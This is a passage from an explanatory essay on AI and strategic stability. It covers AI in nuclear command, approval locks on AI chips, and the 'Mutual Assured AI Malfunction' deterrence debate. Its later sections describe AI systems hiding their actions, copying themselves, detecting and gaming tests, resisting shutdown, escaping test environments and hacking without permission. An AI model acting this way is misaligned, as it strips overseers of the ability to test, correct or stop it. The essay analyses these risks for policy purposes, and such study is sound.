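AI could also help people control nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense continuously checks the reliability of everyone who works with them, looking at matters such as debts, drinking and mental health. Lin suggests that AI could sort through this information and flag problems for people to review. It could also help confirm the identity of anyone seeking access to a weapon, such as by recognising their walk. These uses leave time for review, and a mistake would usually be easy to correct. Such tools would not help much with problems that people know about but don't fix. General Wade, for example, worried that General Power, the head of SAC, was not stable, but Power kept his command.

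Early warning is harder, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, which might reduce the pressure to act on a false alarm. Armed forces also have good reasons to be careful, since they test their equipment, want it to work and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. But there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train an AI on, so engineers would have to use simulations. In November 1979 NORAD's live screens showed a simulated attack as real, and an AI trained on simulations might be especially likely to repeat that mistake.

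Faster detection might not give the president more time to decide, because planners could respond by expecting a faster decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report, describes the US Department of Defense's strategy as "AI-first", with an emphasis on speed. One participant in the meeting behind the report argued that slow human channels can calm a crisis.

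Horowitz thinks the outcome will depend mainly on whether a state believes its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. A confident state has little reason to take risks with AI, while one that fears losing its weapons may accept more automation to save time. The argument is theoretical, as Horowitz acknowledges, but it fits the superpowers' reasons for adopting launch on warning. By the same reasoning, AI could raise the risk without being used in nuclear command, if one state used it to find another's submarines.

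In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that the Pentagon is for now giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications continues. They see modest progress in getting nuclear states to promise human control of nuclear weapons.

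Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system, because its output can enter the assessments that leaders read during a crisis without anyone telling them. Intelligence analysis, where the Pentagon is concentrating its efforts, is an obvious route. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This modest rule would probably be easier to follow than a numerical limit, but it would work only if analysts knew which of their sources had used AI.

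### Permissive action links for AI

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, have inspired proposals for similar locks on AI. Hatz cites Ding's research on sharing nuclear safety technology as a guide to whether "Permissive Action Links for AI" could work. One such lock could prevent an AI chip from running, or a large training run from starting, until several parties had approved it. A company, its government and an international inspectorate might each hold part of the code.

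In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assessed how ready such controls were. They rated controls built into the chips low, which by their definition means that no working prototypes existed. They rated monitoring and restrictions for whole data centres as ready to use. A government could therefore inspect data centres long before it could rely on controls inside each chip.

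| | PAL on a nuclear weapon | Approval lock on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Where the lock is | In or on the weapon | In the machine that trains or runs the AI |
| Who holds the code | The weapon's owner | Several parties, perhaps including rivals |
| Whom it restrains | Troops, allies and thieves | The chips' owner as well |
| What a thief gets | One locked weapon | A copy of the AI that can run on unlocked chips |
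| If no code arrives | The weapon cannot be used | Training or other work stops |

A PAL lets an owner keep control of a weapon in someone else's hands, and the owner alone decides when to release the code. Shared approval would restrain the owner too, which makes it a stronger safeguard against a reckless company or government but also much harder to accept. Pakistani officials feared that American locks would hide an off switch, and a chip that needs a foreign government's approval would openly have one.

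Requiring several approvals raises the same trade-off as requiring all of a set of switches to close or only any two. Suppose each of three parties wrongly approves one dangerous training run in ten and wrongly blocks one harmless run in ten. If all three must agree, only one dangerous run in 1,000 goes ahead, but about 27% of harmless runs are blocked. If any two are enough, about 2.8% of dangerous runs go ahead and 2.8% of harmless ones are blocked. A blocked training run causes delay and costs money, while a locked weapon may be useless after an attack, so the owner of the chips can tolerate more wrongly blocked runs. A government that thought it was losing a race for powerful AI might disagree. The calculation assumes that the parties judge independently, which they would not do if all three relied on the company's own safety tests.

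The biggest difference from a real PAL is that a lock on the chips does not protect the weights, the very large file of numbers that is essentially the trained AI model. The Minuteman enable panel likewise did not protect the warhead. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief can also make more copies, and disabling one has no effect on the others, whereas disabling a stolen bomb ends the danger from that bomb.

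A stolen copy of a powerful model would be of limited use if nearly all suitable chips had locks, because the model needs a lot of computing power to run. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had carried a lock from the start, unlocked chips would soon have provided only about a tenth of the total. But better methods can reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, which is one reason Barnett and colleagues consider limits on some AI research.

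A model that could run only on particular hardware would be closer to a real PAL, because a stolen copy would be hard to use anywhere else. They rated the readiness of this technique as low too, and that of security for the weights as medium. A lock on training would have to be in place before anyone trained a dangerous model. Refusing to approve the next training run would not affect a model that already existed, and controlling that model would depend on guarding its weights and the chips that could run it.

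## Deterrence when the AI may not obey its owner, 2025 to 2026

Guarding an AI model's weights keeps thieves and rivals from taking the model, but does not ensure that the model does what its owner wants. Governments practicing nuclear deterrence never had to deal with a weapon that might act against the state that built it. They exchanged threats and promises on the assumption that each could keep its own weapons from firing. If an AI might ignore its government, a rival that trusts the government still has reason to fear the AI.

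Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known attempt at a theory of deterrence that includes the fear that an AI may not obey its owner. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

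### How MAIM would work

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

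A state that learns a rival has started such a recursion has a reason to wreck the project before it finishes, because its survival is at stake whether or not the rival keeps control of the resulting AI. A rival that keeps control may be able to dominate every other country, while an uncontrolled AI may endanger them all, including the country that built it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely result of a full-speed recursion, because current safeguards are only partly reliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

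Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the danger of losing control of an AI gives even allies a reason to object. Allies may believe a government's promise not to attack them, but the government cannot make that promise for an AI it does not control.

A state would start by spying on the rival's developers. It might then corrupt their training data or make their chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

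Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so each side needs weapons that can survive one. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous, which works only while such projects remain easy to wreck. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and let inspectors check what the centres are used for. They see the standoff as temporary and suggest that states might eventually jointly supervise a slow process in which AI develops better AI, and share the benefits.

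In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney set out the theory in order to criticise it. They doubted that any country could get far enough ahead to dominate, because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could quickly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely states are to behave as MAIM predicts. China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless and then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. The United States would then have to back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the chances of these three steps at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier steps happen, for an overall chance of about 25%. The figures are one analyst's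 guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

MAIM requires states to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they will, because satellite images can reveal data centres but not a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less than leading American ones. A government could also misread a large purchase of chips for a commercial cloud service as a secret race for superintelligence. Spying to monitor a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its methods.

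NORAD's officers could check satellite data against radar. AI recursively improving itself might have no comparable physical sign, because the chips it runs on could just as well be serving ordinary customers.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a secret recursion in a given year. Intelligence agencies would detect a real one 80% of the time, but would also falsely report one in 10% of the years without one. A report would then be right only about 30% of the time, so most sabotage based on these reports would hit a harmless project. If inspections cut the rate of false reports to 1%, a report would be right about 81% of the time.

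Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state prepared to act on warnings is more likely to act on a false one. Launch on warning created the same problem. Arnold also fears that each side would strike early because it expected the other to.

Inspections are a better answer, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety organisation, considers the plan for obtaining them circular. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage might supply enough information to start the process, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but the riskiest period would then come first, when states had the least reliable information.

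### Red lines and the cost of sabotage

A red line is a limit that one state warns another not to cross. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at recursion, when thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), AI agents already had a crucial role in AI engineering by 2026. Human researchers may stop mattering gradually rather than on a particular day.

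Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has knocked out the American power grid. They add that, by most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Early, mild sabotage could show a rival where the limit lies.

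The power grid is an imperfect comparison. The generals left their response vague, but everyone, including the attacker, would notice a blackout. An AI company might cross the line without knowing it, because developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. MIRI would prefer a much earlier limit, based on chip factories or the amount of computing power in one place. A rival could monitor such a limit far more easily, but it would mean giving up useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

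Even a clear threat may not be strong enough to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its AI project or a rival destroys it.

The compliance model from nuclear deterrence makes this objection more precise. In that model, a state holds back only if what it gives up is worth less than the damage from punishment multiplied by the added risk of punishment. Suppose that racing for superintelligence is worth 50 to a state and that it has invested another 10. If sabotage would destroy both, the damage is 60, and the state will hold back only if racing makes sabotage at least 83 percentage points more likely. If sabotage would merely delay the project, doing 30 in damage, the state will race even if sabotage is certain.

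MIRI thinks delay is the more likely result. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. To deter a determined state, a rival might therefore have to threaten its wider economy or armed forces, which would make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a visible recursion might alarm leaders as much as those missiles did.

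Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop a race, because it would force the racing state to spend money on defences and might push it towards safer methods. This argument is plausible, but it is more modest than the claim that MAIM would keep states from racing at all.

Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who helped write the RAND commentary, favour making AI projects harder to wreck. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for a more resilient AI industry, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience should make states less nervous about surprise attacks, as protected nuclear forces did. But if a company lost control of its AI, the same defences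 would make the AI harder for outsiders to stop.

### A bomb that fails and an AI that disobeys

Modern warheads are safe largely because nothing in an accident is trying to set them off. A fire would reach a gap in the metal barrier around the firing circuit only by chance. But the signal that closes a strong link is not secret, so the link would not stop a person who wanted to send it.

Rendall and colleagues stress that an AI with a goal its owner does not share needs neither malice nor consciousness to be dangerous. Training rewards an AI for doing what its developers want, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Almost any of those goals would be easier to achieve if nobody switched the AI off. A sufficiently capable system might therefore hide what it was doing, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running.

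A barrier that fails once in 1,000 accidents protects well if accidents are rare, but it protects poorly against an AI that keeps trying. If the AI tries 1,000 separate ways around the barrier, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of working, it has a 63% chance of getting through. Permissive action links guarded against repeated attempts by limiting how many wrong codes a person could enter. An AI's owner could shut it down after its first attempt, but only if somebody noticed the attempt.

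AI models are also harder to test. Sandia's engineers could burn and crush a strong link in a laboratory, and the metal would behave the same way as in a crash of the same severity. Rendall and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model, write that leading AI models can often detect tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

If an AI passes about 3,000 tests without a failure, its owner can normally be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. But suppose the AI recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, whatever it would do elsewhere. Only the other 300 tests are informative, and they can rule out only a failure rate above about 1%. The owner may not know how many tests the AI recognised, and so may still believe that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

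A bomb also stays where it lands. The Air Force never recovered part of a bomb that fell at Goldsboro, but it knew roughly where the part was and could stop people from digging there. An AI that escaped could put copies of itself on computers in many countries, and an owner who deleted one could not be sure it was the last. Sabotage might therefore prevent a loss of control but could do little to reverse one. That puts pressure on states to attack early, when they have the least evidence that an attack is necessary.

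Some sabotage might cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect corrupted training to produce a disappointing AI, but corrupted training could instead damage the AI's safeguards and leave its abilities intact. The United States, by contrast, sometimes offered to help its nuclear rivals improve the locks on their weapons.

### What a promise is worth

The compliance model also applies to a promise made by a state that may not control its AI. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a state promises not to use its AI against a rival if the rival gives up something worth 50. The rival would lose 1,000 if the AI attacked. If the state controls the AI, the chance of an attack is 20% if the rival refuses and 1% if it complies. If the state has lost control, the chance is 50% either way.

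| Chance that the owner controls the AI | Chance of attack if the rival refuses | Chance of attack if it complies | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1% | 200 | 60 |
| 90% | 23% | 6% | 230 | 109 |
| 50% | 35% | 26% | 350 | 305 |
| 20% | 44% | 40% | 440 | 452 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 500 | 550 |

If the owner cannot control the AI, the promise is worthless, because the danger no longer depends on what the rival does. With these numbers, the rival stops complying once the chance that the owner has control falls below about 26%.

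At a 50% chance of control, the rival still does better by complying than by refusing, but complying leaves it with a one-in-four chance of disaster. If it could destroy the AI through sabotage, at an expected loss of 200 from retaliation, it would prefer sabotage to compliance whenever the chance of control was below about 71%. This result supports the MAIM argument that fear of losing control would push states towards sabotage, even against an owner they trusted, but it assumes that sabotage would succeed, which MIRI doubts.

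An AI's owner has its own reasons to be careful because, as Delaney notes, an AI that nobody controls could disempower both the United States and China. By contrast, a badly designed bomb endangered North Carolina but did not threaten the country's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that rivalry would override this caution. Some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red, and officials in an AI race might similarly accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, so a 10% risk is about 33,000 times higher than his limit.

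Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control each new system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) suggests a public agreement that anyone who breaks a treaty on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. The agreement would also set out, for the future AI itself, how people wanted it to put right the breach that created it. This could help if the AI were at least roughly aligned with human values, but an AI that ignored its owner would probably ignore a treaty too.

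### The case for living with imperfect control

The model in the table treats control as something an owner either has or lacks, which may be too crude. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose it at one level and keep it at another. A company might be unable to direct one of its AI agents but still able to disconnect it from the network. A country could suffer serious damage from a runaway AI and still be able to feed its people and choose its government.

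Owners also have more ways to correct an AI than they had with a bomb. They can monitor its work, retrain it, confine it to a closed network or shut down the computers it runs on. They can test thousands of copies at little cost, and go back to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. Even Hendrycks and colleagues considered the individual AI systems of early 2025 reasonably controllable. In Vaid's experiments, one model never copied a cheat that many others did, which suggests better training can help.

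Nuclear history gives this view some support. Minuteman crews held their own unlock codes until 1977, and missile officers at Malmstrom could apparently launch without authorisation in 1962, yet neither lapse led to a war. But a nuclear weapon does nothing while its owner works out how to make it safer. The first weapon with modern safety switches entered service sixteen years after the Goldsboro crash. Software is much quicker to fix than a warhead, but during a recursion the owner might have only weeks before a more capable system replaced the one it had just learned to control.

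The argument for imperfect control is therefore much stronger for today's AI than for AI that recursively improves itself. Rendall and colleagues warn that success with today's AI could make people complacent about self-improving AI, just as decades without a nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence will never fail.

### Evidence from 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published tests of how well OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2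 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions were favourable because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience.

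The model was doing what the testers had asked, so the result is evidence of ability, not disobedience. It still matters for MAIM, because cheap, skilled hacking would make it easier for a state to sabotage a rival's AI project, as Hendrycks and colleagues assumed. But they also advised companies to protect their models against terrorists and accept that a superpower could get in. Keeping terrorists out becomes much harder if a small group can buy hacking as skilled as a superpower's for $50. An AI that can break into a well-designed network may also be able to escape from a similar network meant to contain it.

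There is also some evidence of AI systems disobeying. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who campaign against building superintelligence, recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission that summer and hacked other companies. Researchers have also found that some models resist shutdown in tests. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator warned in September 2026 about advanced models escaping from the closed environments where developers test them. MAIM depends on rivals taking that danger seriously.

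Some companies have begun to write rules for models that might not obey. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. In nuclear terms, Microsoft has chosen "never" over "always". It can accept that trade-off because a company usually loses only some time or money when a task goes unfinished, but an army that relied on AI in battle might choose differently.

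Microsoft's draft code is closer to an order given to officers than to a permissive action link, the lock on a bomb that blocks an officer who ignores the rules. Microsoft's rule would work only if training made the model follow it. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more cautious in October. He said companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under someone else's influence, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He also said an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

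Nadella's approach does not depend on the model obeying, which makes it sounder than a code of conduct alone. Armed forces take a similar approach to the people who handle nuclear weapons, with background checks, limited access and the two-person rule. Those precautions work because a second officer may refuse to go along with the first. A company that used one copy of a model to supervise another would have much less reason to expect a refusal. A person supervising either copy would have to notice the problem in time to stop it.
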